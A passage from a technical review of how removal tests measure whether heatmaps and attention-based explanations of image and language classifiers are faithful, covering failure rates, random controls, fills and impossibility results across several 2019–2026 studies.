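Anyone who wants to report how often highlighted regions fail has to make four choices: what to count, how small a change to treat as zero, what to put in place of the removed part, and which control the result must beat. For $N$ inputs, each with a highlighted region $R_i$, the two failure rates are

$$\text{no-effect rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\,|\Delta_c(R_i)| \le \varepsilon\,\big], \qquad \text{wrong-way rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\Delta_c(R_i) < -\varepsilon\big]$$

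The failure rate can differ greatly depending on whether failures are counted by network or by picture. Suppose Grad-CAM beats random masks on average for each of ten networks, but on only 60% of each network's pictures. Its failure rate is then 0% by network and 40% by picture.

*Back to the Baseline* compares more than 15 attribution methods under different fills, using a ResNet-50 and over 2,000 ImageNet pictures. The fills were noise, a single value, material from the same picture such as local averages, and versions of the picture that keep only part of its frequency spectrum or phase. The ranking of the methods changed with the fill, so a failure rate measured with one fill may not hold for another.

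*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of heatmaps for mammograms, uses two different controls. To test the heatmap, it compares removing the most salient pixels with removing the least salient, which is easier to pass than a comparison with random pixels if the least salient pixels matter less than average. To test whether the classifier uses the lesion, it measures the effect of filling in the lesion from the surrounding tissue, then subtracts the average effect of doing the same to up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. Matching the shape avoids the unfair comparison between compact regions and scattered pixels.

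No published benchmark appears to measure, across many models and methods, how often removing the highlighted region leaves confidence unchanged or raises it. Most papers report averages. The per-image figure they report most often is the increase in confidence described earlier, which counts successes under the usual definition, as in the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025). The 7.5% that the sign-language study reports for Grad-CAM is therefore not a failure rate.

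Two studies described earlier come closer to measuring how common these failures are. In Han and Kim's study of heart scans, neither replacement reached the threshold in 62% of cases for one network and 13% for the other. Liu and colleagues found that plain attention indicated the wrong direction of effect for 28% to 40% of inputs, depending on the task, but they set no tolerance and had no random control. Other figures don't measure frequency, because the disconnected strip in VGG-16 gives the strength of false highlights, ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained networks, and the negative mean in the deepfake study combines real and fake faces.

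### The dispute over attention weights in 2019

In 2019, researchers who study text began arguing about highlights that had no effect on a classifier's decision. At the time, many of them displayed attention weights as explanations. Most of the classifiers were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and build a representation of each word in context. A single attention layer then combined these representations into a weighted sum.

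In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace shuffled the attention weights of trained networks and found that the output often changed little. For each input, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output nearly the same, and they usually found some. They argued that if two very different sets of weights give the same prediction, a heatmap of one set can't be presented as the reason for it.

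In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith erased attention weights by setting them to zero and rescaling the others to sum to 1, then checked whether the predicted class changed. Erasing the highest weight usually left the class the same, although it changed the class more often than erasing a random weight did. When they erased weights from the highest down, they often had to remove a large share before the class changed. Erasing weights in an order that used the gradient tended to change the class sooner.

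In a recurrent network, the classifier can still use a word whose weight has been set to zero, because the representations of neighbouring words contain information about it. Counting only changes of class also misses large falls in confidence.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each input while keeping the rest of the network fixed, whereas a real network computes its weights from the input with one set of learned parameters. They trained complete networks to reproduce the original predictions with different attention, and found it harder to make the weights diverge. They also found that replacing the learned weights with equal ones hardly affected accuracy on some datasets. Attention wasn't needed there, so those datasets were a poor test of whether it explains anything. Finally,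 they gave the learned weights to a simpler model that processed each word without its context. The weights helped this model more than equal weights or the deliberately altered ones did, which suggests that they contain information about which words matter.

They argue more broadly that a prediction can have more than one explanation. The alternative weights prove only that the original set isn't unique. The original could still be a valid explanation, just as one cue in a picture can be sufficient even when a second one is too. The dispute also produced no failure rate that applies to current language models, which have many attention layers, while the networks in the dispute had only one.

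### Fifty-six settings with language models

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The four English tasks were judging the sentiment of short film reviews (SST-2) and long ones (IMDB), deciding how two sentences are logically related (e-SNLI), and sorting news by topic (AG News). They used two attribution methods, attention averaged over all layers and the gradient, which gave 56 combinations of model, task and method.

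For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens (words or parts of words) with the highest scores, deleted the rest, and calculated how much of the prediction survived:

$$\text{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(x_r) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the score for the full text, $s(x_r)$ the score with only the kept tokens $r$, and $s(\varnothing)$ the score for an empty input. In their example, a review scores 0.78, the two kept words "gorgeous" and "seductive" score 0.72, and an empty input scores 0.50, so the two words keep 79% of the signal. They repeated the calculation with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beat, averaged over up to 500 texts per setting. They call an explanation worse than random if its win rate is below 50%.

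| Method | Task | Settings below 50% | Lowest and highest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Short reviews | 1 of 7 | 45.4% – 68.4% |
| Attention | Long reviews | 1 of 7 | 44.0% – 94.9% |
| Attention | Sentence pairs | 0 of 7 | 63.7% – 86.4% |
| Attention | News topics | 2 of 7 | 47.5% – 70.8% |
| Gradient | Short reviews | 5 of 7 | 40.5% – 56.0% |
| Gradient | Long reviews | 2 of 7 | 42.6% – 91.4% |
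| Gradient | Sentence pairs | 2 of 7 | 29.5% – 97.2% |
| Gradient | News topics | 5 of 7 | 39.1% – 60.7% |

Of the 56 settings, 18 were below 50%, and 14 of those used the gradient. Basu and Chakraborty found that the gradient often gave its highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. In a review containing "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the highest-scoring word was "a", and the explanation did worse than all 50 random sets.

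Scores with no connection to the model would also fall below 50% in roughly half of the settings by chance, or about 14 in 28. But chance can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient's results vary far too widely. On the same task with different models, the gradient had both the lowest and the highest win rates in the table.

Nine of the 18 settings lie within five points of 50%, and only two are below 40%. Basu and Chakraborty print confidence intervals for five other settings, and the widest extends 5.5 points either way. If the 18 settings had intervals that wide, those nine could not be distinguished from 50%. Ties also count as losses, which matters only for very short texts. If the test keeps one word out of five, a random choice picks the same word as the explanation a fifth of the time, so an uninformative explanation would win only 40% of comparisons.

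The test keeps the highlighted tokens and deletes the others, so a low win rate doesn't mean that removing the highlighted tokens would have no effect. If a prediction needs two words together and the explanation marks only one, keeping only that word would lose the prediction, but so would removing it. The two kinds of test gave very different results in the sign-language study. Deleting pixels in the order of Grad-CAM++ gave an area of 0.110, clearly better than the 0.211 for random order. But when the researchers kept the pixels that Grad-CAM++ highlighted and darkened the rest, confidence fell by 97.4% on average. The picture's unnatural darkness may have caused part of that fall.

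The result also depends on what happens to the other tokens. In a second version of the test, Basu and Chakraborty replaced them with tokens from other texts instead of deleting them. This moved 5 of the 28 attention settings across the 55% win rate that they treat as the start of positive evidence. The win rate changed most for Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, falling from 86.4% to 42.6%. On long reviews, the same model's win rate rose from 71.3% to 91.8%. The four attention settings below 50% with deletion stayed below 50% with replacement, and three more fell below it.

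Even the wording of the prompt had a large effect. On sentence pairs, the gradient's win rate for GPT-2 was 14.7% with one prompt and 68.6% with another. GPT-2 chose the correct label out of three only 31% to 34% of the time in these tests, which is no better than guessing. The lowest figure in the table, 29.5%, comes from this model and task, so it is weak evidence about explanations of a working classifier.

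GPT-2 also had very low win rates on French reviews when 20% of tokens were kept, at 15.8% for attention and 14.8% for the gradient. But in a separate check in the paper, which varied the share of tokens kept, the corresponding rates at 20% were 49.0% and 49.6%. The paper does not explain the difference.

Despite these problems, the study gives strong evidence for using a random control. In a further experiment, Basu and Chakraborty removed steps from the written reasoning of larger models, and judged the chosen steps both by *ERASER*'s raw scores and by comparison with random steps. The two verdicts disagreed in 53 of 120 settings, and in 49 of these only the raw score was favourable. For one Llama model with 70 billion parameters, comprehensiveness was 0.95 on commonsense questions, but the chosen steps beat random ones only 19% of the time, because removing almost any steps damaged the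 answer.

### Thirty grains of rock

A comparison with random removal can also be too imprecise to support a conclusion, as Wood, Karakuş and Eyüpoğlu (2026) show in *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis*. They re-analysed tests of a vision transformer that identifies grains in thin slices of rock. The model assigns each grain to one of 25 categories using two photographs, one in plane-polarised light and one in cross-polarised light, and it was right for 62.3% of grains.

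The removal test used 30 correctly classified grains from 29 slices. The researchers divided each photograph into small areas of similar colour and ranked the areas by each of five attribution methods. They then replaced the areas in that order with the photograph's mean colour, in 20 steps, leaving the other photograph intact. They scored each order by the area above the curve of the correct class's probability, relative to its starting value, so a higher score is better. The control, an average of three random orders, scored 0.145 in plane-polarised light and 0.183 in cross-polarised light.

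The table shows each method's average lead over random order, with the interval corrected for multiple comparisons, and the number of grains on which the method beat random order.

| Method | Plane-polarised: lead | Grains | Cross-polarised: lead | Grains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.005 (−0.047 to 0.057) | 13 of 30 | 0.048 (−0.021 to 0.117) | 20 of 30 |
| Gradient-weighted attention within a photograph | 0.031 (−0.035 to 0.098) | 16 of 30 | 0.057 (−0.035 to 0.150) | 19 of 30 |
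| Gradient-weighted attention between photographs | −0.043 (−0.097 to 0.011) | 9 of 30 | 0.027 (−0.072 to 0.126) | 15 of 30 |
| Attention between photographs | −0.024 (−0.080 to 0.033) | 11 of 30 | −0.019 (−0.098 to 0.061) | 13 of 30 |
| Attention rollout | −0.031 (−0.078 to 0.015) | 10 of 30 | 0.015 (−0.065 to 0.096) | 16 of 30 |

Before the correction, four of these ten intervals excluded zero, two in the methods' favour and two against. But Wood and colleagues made 41 comparisons, including those between methods and between photographs. If nothing differed and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one 95% interval would exclude zero is $1 - 0.95^{41}$, or 88%. To allow for this, and for the overlap between comparisons, they resampled the slices 10,000 times and recorded the largest of the 41 deviations each time. They then extended each interval 3.085 standard errors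 either way, instead of the roughly 1.96 needed for a single comparison. All 41 corrected intervals include zero.

This doesn't show that the heatmaps are equivalent to random order. Grad-CAM's corrected interval in cross-polarised light includes both zero and a lead of 0.117, which would be 64% of the random order's score. To show equivalence, the researchers would have had to choose a margin they considered negligible, say 0.02, and show that the whole interval lay within it. They set no margin, and even the narrowest of the ten intervals extends almost 0.047 either way. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, narrowing Grad-CAM's interval to ±0.02 would take about 12 times as many slices, or roughly 350.

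The test may also have made it hard for the methods to score well, because the classifier could still use the other photograph. When removing a whole photograph barely affects the classifier, no ranking of that photograph's parts can score well. In a separate sample of 706 correctly classified grains, replacing an entire photograph with its mean colour lowered the probability of the correct class by an average of 0.281 for plane-polarised light and 0.419 for cross-polarised light.

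The results for single grains are closer to a failure rate. Over all methods and photographs, the heatmap's order did no better than random in 158 of 300 cases (53%), close to what uninformative heatmaps would produce. Of all 360 scores, including those for random orders, 39 were negative, meaning that the probability of the correct class was above its starting value on average over the curve. At most 39 of the 300 heatmap orders (13%) can therefore have had a negative score. As with AOPC, the sign of a whole curve doesn't show whether removing the brightest area raised confidence, so this figure doesn't measure how often that happened.

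### Tests that heatmaps passed

Ahmed and Syfullah's sign-language study is one of the clearest successes. They trained a small network to recognise the 38 hand signs of the Bangla alphabet with 96.37% accuracy. Over 200 test pictures, deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order gave an area of 0.081, against 0.211 for random order. Random order is a demanding control because, if the network hasn't been retrained, scattered gaps can disrupt it more than a compact hole does.

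Ahmed and Syfullah also ran the same test with Mandal in the leaf study, where both heatmaps did worse than random order. A hand occupies a small part of the picture, so following a heatmap can remove most of the evidence in a few steps, whereas a diseased leaf fills the frame. How often a method succeeds may therefore depend heavily on how concentrated the evidence is.

As in the leaf study, the random order's areas for deletion and insertion differ widely (0.211 and 0.605), which suggests that the two tests used different fills. This doesn't undermine the comparison on deletion if Grad-CAM and the random order had the same fill in that test.

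In *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs*, Behrad, Tuytelaars and Wagemans (2026) examined the effect of removing only a classifier's most highlighted region. Their model divides a picture into seven regions, summarises each as a list of numbers, and uses attention between the regions to classify the composition, for example as a single centred shape or as perspective. They scored each region by the total attention weight on its outgoing connections and removed regions by setting their numbers to zero.

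On 9,600 test photographs, removing the highest-scored region lowered the probability of the predicted classes by 0.180 on average, compared with 0.037 for a random region. The difference is larger than it looks, because a random choice among seven regions picks the highest-scored one a seventh of the time. If the highest-scored region accounts for 0.180, the other six must average about

$$\frac{7 \times 0.037 - 0.180}{6} \approx 0.013$$

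so the highest-scored region had about 14 times the effect of a typical other region. Keeping only the three highest-scored regions also worked much better than keeping the three lowest, with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 73.83% against 36.87%.

These results are for photographs. When Behrad and colleagues trained the model to score the composition of paintings, the attention weights were nearly uniform, so they could not have singled out an important region. For the photographs, they removed regions inside the network, which shows that the classifier used the numbers for the highlighted region. Covering the same area of the photograph could have a different effect, because those numbers may include information from elsewhere in the picture. The regions also differ in size, so part of the advantage could come from high scores for large regions.

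*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) also reports success with internal removal. The researchers scored features in transformers that combine several kinds of input, using attention rollout, Integrated Gradients and a combination of rollout with the gradient. On every dataset they tested, setting the highest-scored features to zero reduced performance more than setting the same number of random features to zero.

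Developers can also train a network to do better on such tests. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a training objective that rewards Grad-CAM maps that fall on the labelled object and penalises highlights elsewhere. Across six architectures and three datasets, the area under the removal curve was 39% lower than for networks trained with a rival form of guidance. But Hundal and colleagues did not also remove pixels in random order as a baseline for either set of networks. Confidence could have fallen faster because the new networks were more sensitive to any missing pixels, rather than because their heatmaps ranked the pixels better.

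### The results side by side

The rows of this table can't be combined into one failure rate, since they count different things.

| Study | Unit | Test | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and Chakraborty | 56 combinations of model, task and method | Keep the top 20% of tokens, delete the rest | 50 random sets per text | 18 worse than random |
| Basu and Chakraborty | 28 combinations, attention only | Keep the top 20%, replace the rest | 50 random sets per text | 7 worse than random |
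| Wood and colleagues | 10 pairings of method and photograph type | Replace areas with the mean colour | 3 random orders per photograph | None distinguishable from random after correction |
| Wood and colleagues | 300 heatmap orders | Same | Same | 158 no better than random |
| Han and Kim | Single heart scans, two networks | Replace the ventricle or highlighted cells outside it | Regions of equal size | Neither reached the threshold in 62% and 13% |
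| Liu and colleagues | Single texts and questions about pictures | Remove the top-scored item | None | Wrong direction in 28–40% for plain attention |
| Sign-language study | Average over 200 pictures | Delete pixels in heatmap order | Random order | Area 0.081, against 0.211 for random (lower is better) |
| Mandal and colleagues | Average over 200 pictures | Delete pixels in heatmap order | Random order | Areas 0.356 and 0.340, against 0.225 for random |
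| Behrad and colleagues | Average over 9,600 photographs | Set one region's numbers to zero | Random region | Drop of 0.180, against 0.037 for random |

The choice of inputs probably makes some of these results look better than they would in ordinary use. Wood and colleagues tested only grains that the classifier classified correctly, and Behrad and colleagues measured only classes to which the model gave a probability above 0.5. In the insertion curves described earlier, late rises in confidence typically occurred when the prediction was wrong.

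The researchers' aims may also affect how often failures are reported. Basu and Chakraborty aimed to show that existing tests miss failures, while the researchers in the sign-language and leaf studies used heatmaps to support claims about their own networks. In the sign-language study, they treat the deletion result as confirmation that the network relies on the hand. In the leaf study, the same test gave unfavourable results for the heatmaps, and the researchers describe deletion as less informative and rely on insertion. Their reason is plausible, but if researchers often discount or leave out unfavourable tests, published results will understate the failure rate.

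The 56 settings are also not all independent evidence, because they come from only seven models and four datasets. One model with unusual gradients can account for up to four failures. None of the seven models has more than 8 billion parameters. Outsiders can't run the same test on closed commercial models, because computing attention and gradient scores requires access to a model's internal values.

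## What a failed removal test shows about the decision process

People often treat a failed removal test as proof that the heatmap is wrong. Their argument goes like this:

1. A bright region on the heatmap is one that influenced the output.
2. Removing a region measures its influence.
3. Removing the bright region left the score unchanged or raised it.
4. The heatmap therefore misrepresents how the classifier reached its decision.

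A failed removal test shows an error in the attribution method only if "influence" means the same thing in the heatmap as in the test. Often it doesn't, so a heatmap can fail even when the method worked correctly. The test may also not measure influence at all, for example if the fill that replaces the removed region changes the score by itself.

### Four meanings of "influence"

A bright region could be one where a slight change would alter the score (local sensitivity), one that receives a large share of the score, one the classifier needs for its decision (necessity), or one that is enough for that decision by itself (sufficiency).

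Suppose a classifier recognises a bird either by its head or by its wing and tail together. The score is 0.9 with all three parts visible, 0.8 with only the wing and tail, 0.6 with only the head or the head and one other part, 0.1 with only the wing or only the tail, and 0 with none of them.

| Part | Score with only this part | Drop after removing it | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
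| Wing | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Tail | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

The head comes closest to being enough by itself and has the largest Shapley value, but removing it lowers the score least. With a tolerance of 0.1, the brightest part of an exact Shapley heatmap would be a no-effect highlight. Which part is better to mark also depends on the *ERASER* measure used. Marking the head gives better sufficiency (0.3 against 0.8, lower is better), while marking the wing gives better comprehensiveness (0.3 against 0.1, higher is better).

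Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals also occur with a third criterion, infidelity. It treats the heatmap's values $\phi$ as predictions of how much the score will fall when the input changes by $I$, and averages the squared error:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

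The example has four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three heatmaps by the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of each map's two highest-ranked features.

| Heatmap values | Two highest features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
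|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each criterion ranks a different heatmap highest. The first heatmap exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but keeping only features 1 and 2 leaves a score of 1 out of 20 points. Removing either feature 3 or feature 4 alone hardly changes the score, but removing both lowers it by 19 points. Adding a feature never lowers the score in this example, so evidence against the class doesn't cause the reversals.

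Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a general requirement that explanations be faithful does not specify what claim about the model an explanation represents. They credit a similar view to Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, who called the requirement "vague and incomplete" and proposed that an explanation should be faithful to the chain of causes people read into it. Shanklin and colleagues would instead choose the criterion based on the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

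Lenders in the United States must give applicants the principal reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a lender's model adds 4 to the log-odds of default when an applicant has both a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit, but adds nothing for either alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the joint factors, so a notice limited to two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either joint factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

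Removing one factor at a time isn't always the better guide, though. If either of two factors were enough to trigger the penalty, it would remain when only one was removed, so the test would leave out both. Shanklin and colleagues don't choose a rule for such interactions.

They also argue that the criteria all measure an explanation's accuracy against the model's behaviour, and differ only in what the explanation is taken to mean. This is partly because they considered only criteria that compare the model's scores on different inputs. Someone could reasonably hold that a faithful explanation must also match the computation inside the network. Tests that only alter inputs can't check this, because two networks can give identical scores on every input but compute them differently.

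### What attributions can't reveal about a model

A user might hope to avoid this ambiguity by choosing a method with good mathematical properties. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that two popular properties don't help with many questions about a model's behaviour. One is completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline distribution $\mu$:

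$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

The other property is linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution must be the same as it would be if that feature's function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output changes when feature $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. It requires the baseline to include values of the feature outside this range. It also requires the class of possible models to be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

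A one-feature example shows why these conditions cause trouble. Let the feature be 1, the baseline 0 and the range 0.8 to 1.2. Take three models with these outputs inside the range:

$$f_A(x) = 1, \qquad f_B(x) = 1 + 5(x-1), \qquad f_C(x) = 1 - 5(x-1)$$

Below 0.8, let each model continue in a straight line to an output of 0 at $x=0$. All three now have $f(1)-f(0)=1$, so any complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1. But a small increase in the feature has no effect in $f_A$, raises the output in $f_B$ and lowers it in $f_C$.

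The theorem states this limit in terms of two error rates. A user looks only at the attribution and decides which of two behaviours the model has. Specificity is the user's lowest chance of being right over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the lowest chance over all models with the second. For every complete and linear method, and every decision rule,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

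Tossing a coin already achieves a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each. A zero attribution doesn't guarantee that changing the feature has no effect, and a positive one doesn't guarantee that increasing it raises the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

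The theorem applies to only some removal tests. In the example, replacing 1 with the baseline value 0 lowers all three outputs by exactly 1, as the attribution predicts. If Integrated Gradients uses a black baseline and the tester also paints the region black, the theorem doesn't apply, because the range would have to include the only baseline value. It can apply if the tester uses a blur, or if the baseline is a varied collection of training images. Even with a matching baseline, interactions can make the attribution differ from the effect of removal, as they do for the bird's head. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM, whose values don't add up to the required difference.

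It also rules out only a worst-case guarantee, and the models on which the user fails might never arise from training. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could identify how the output responded when a feature changed by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Simpler local methods, including the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. But the image tests changed one pixel at a time, so they don't show how well a heatmap identifies important regions.

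For small enough changes, the gradient reliably separates features that matter from those that don't. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% sensitivity whether a model depends on ten pixels, provided its output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

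Like Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, a removal test evaluates the classifier on altered inputs, but it uses far fewer of them. It directly measures what happens when a region turns black. When the result contradicts an exact Shapley or Integrated Gradients map, it may show only that the user misinterpreted the map.

### Whether passing the test proves a heatmap right

*New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) examines tests that keep the highlighted pixels and turn the rest grey. Passing such a test doesn't prove those pixels caused the original prediction, because a search can also find pixels that support a wrong label, as in the earlier "shovel" example.

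A network labelled one picture "bird" with at least 0.99 probability and gave "frog" at most 0.00001. Researchers then searched for a mask for each label and measured the area under the insertion curve. The mask for "bird" scored about 0.90, and the mask for "frog" scored 0.71. The high score for "bird" is therefore weak evidence that its mask covers what the network used.

Gupta and colleagues propose testing a heatmap for every plausible label. Write $f(x,a)$ for the network's probability of label $a$ on the full picture and $g(x,a)$ for the insertion area of the heatmap made for that label. Apart from small constants that stop very unlikely labels from dominating, their two scores are

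$$\text{completeness} = \min\left(\frac{g(x,a)}{f(x,a)},\,1\right), \qquad \text{soundness} = \min\left(\frac{f(x,a)}{g(x,a)},\,1\right)$$

Completeness here means that the highlighted pixels can reproduce the network's support for a label, and soundness means that they don't produce much more support than the full picture does. This sense of completeness is unrelated to the adding-up property in the impossibility theorem.

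In one photograph, the network gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. A lightly smoothed mask had insertion areas of 0.70 and 0.29 for the two labels. Its completeness was perfect for both, but its soundness for "desktop computer" was only 0.44. A more strongly smoothed mask had insertion areas of 0.65 and 0.15. Its completeness was almost as high, and its soundness for "desktop computer" rose to 0.89.

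Low soundness doesn't always mean that a heatmap is misleading. If a mask keeps the computer and hides the desk, the probability of "desktop computer" may rise because the mask has hidden evidence for a competing label. Soundness can also be inflated. When Gupta and colleagues reused the predicted label's map for every other label, soundness rose greatly and completeness did not fall. Class-independent methods such as attention rollout could benefit in the same way.

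Gupta and colleagues also tested maps unrelated to the network, on 1,000 pictures from a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A random map had a deletion area of 0.45, better than two of the five established methods. A fixed blob in the centre of every picture had an insertion area of 0.74, better than four of the five. The blob probably succeeded because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. It may mark the right area in many of these pictures, but it would look the same if the network relied on the background instead. Gupta and colleagues call their two measures "a sanity check rather than a proof".

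### A diagnosis on wafer maps

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) includes enough comparisons to work through a failed test. The study used wafer maps, which are 64 × 64 pixel pictures showing which chips on a round silicon wafer are defective. Four networks sorted the maps into nine classes, such as a scratch or a ring of defects at the edge. Jia and colleagues used Grad-CAM to explain three of the networks (a ResNet-18 with an added attention module, a DenseNet and a Swin transformer) and attention rollout to explain the fourth, a ViT-Tiny transformer.

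The test removes pixels by setting them to zero, the value of the background outside the wafer. Deleting the top 5%, 10% and 20% of Grad-CAM's pixels lowered the ResNet's confidence by only 0.029, 0.046 and 0.136. The table gives deletion areas for all four networks, and lower areas are better. The first three columns use zeros and the last uses a blur.

| Network and its heatmap | Heatmap order | Random order | RISE order | Heatmap order, blur |
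|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| Swin, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ViT, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

Grad-CAM's order was hardly better than random for the ResNet. By itself, this could mean that the map was wrong or that the network had redundant evidence. The RISE result makes redundancy less likely. If average confidence never rises as pixels are removed, an area of 0.091 under RISE's deletion curve limits average confidence to at most $0.091/0.2 \approx 0.46$ once 20% of the pixels are gone. The remaining 80% wasn't enough to keep the network confident, so unless RISE had also removed much of the region Grad-CAM highlighted, that region wasn't enough either.

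On the ViT, Grad-CAM had a deletion area of 0.492, about the same as random order, while attention rollout had 0.221. Both tests used the same network and fill, so the difference comes from the explanations.

The ResNet's maps also look wrong. Jia and colleagues found almost the same bright blob in the upper-left corner for all nine classes, and its position was almost uncorrelated with the defects. Low resolution may be part of the reason. For pictures this small, the last layer of a standard ResNet-18 has a 2 × 2 grid, so Grad-CAM would have only four values for locating a scratch.

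The corner is also a problem for the test because a wafer is round, so the corners of its picture already contain zeros. If the wafer touches all four sides, about 220 pixels in each corner lie outside it, more than the 205 pixels in the top 5% of the picture. Some of the smallest drops may therefore come from replacing zeros with zeros. Highlighting the empty corner would still mislead an engineer looking for defects, but the test couldn't show whether the network used the corner. Counting how many of the removed pixels were already zero would show how much this matters.

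The blur moved the ViT from first to third among the networks and the ResNet from third to first, though it didn't exactly reverse the full order. Jia and colleagues suggest that a blur can leave enough of a compact cluster of defects for the network to recognise. The blur comparison doesn't include a random removal order, so we can't tell whether the ResNet's 0.559 is good. They also didn't repeat the RISE test with a blur. RISE had an advantage over Grad-CAM in the deletion test because it builds its maps by dimming pixels towards zero, the same fill that test uses.

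On photographs of manufactured objects from the MVTec AD dataset, Grad-CAM had a much better deletion area than RISE for the ResNet (0.413 against 0.886), and it also did better for the DenseNet and the Swin. Using finer masks for RISE didn't fix this. A tester who ran only RISE might have concluded that no small set of pixels mattered to the ResNet, but Grad-CAM found pixels that did.

### The order of checks

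Jia and colleagues recommend deciding what the heatmap is for, then comparing it with random order, RISE and a second fill before diagnosing a failure. The wafer case suggests a more detailed sequence, starting with checks whose results could make the later ones meaningless.

| Check | Outcome | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Define what a bright region means | It means a share of the score or local sensitivity | A failed removal doesn't necessarily contradict the heatmap |
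| Compare the pixels before and after filling | They hardly changed | The test removed nothing, so it provides no evidence about the region |
| Repeat with another suitable fill, using random regions of the same size and shape for comparison | The result depends on the fill | The tester can't yet separate the region's effect from the fill's |
| If confidence rose, measure the class's logit and its rivals | The class's logit fell, but its rivals fell further | The region supports the class, but supports a rival more |
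| Remove the region together with other highlighted regions | The joint drop is much larger than the separate drops and the random control | The region may be redundant evidence, so the highlight can be correct |
| Look for influential pixels with another method | Removing them destroys confidence while the original region remains | The original region isn't enough by itself, and the heatmap missed more influential pixels |
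| Look for influential pixels with another method | It finds none | The cause remains undecided, because the second method may also have failed |
| Trace the region's connections to the output | There are none | The region can't affect the decision, and highlighting it is an error |

The redundancy check should use the logit or the margin to avoid saturation. If the result holds across different fills and joint removal shows no redundancy, a drop no larger than the drop from removing a random control region is good evidence that the region had no special importance for this picture, though it doesn't prove that the network never uses the region.

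For the wafer ResNet, the search for other influential pixels gave a clear result, but the pixel count, a second fill for RISE and the joint removals are missing. The evidence supports only the conclusion that Grad-CAM's ranking is a poor guide to which pixels lower the network's confidence when set to zero. It doesn't show that the network ignored the highlighted corner.
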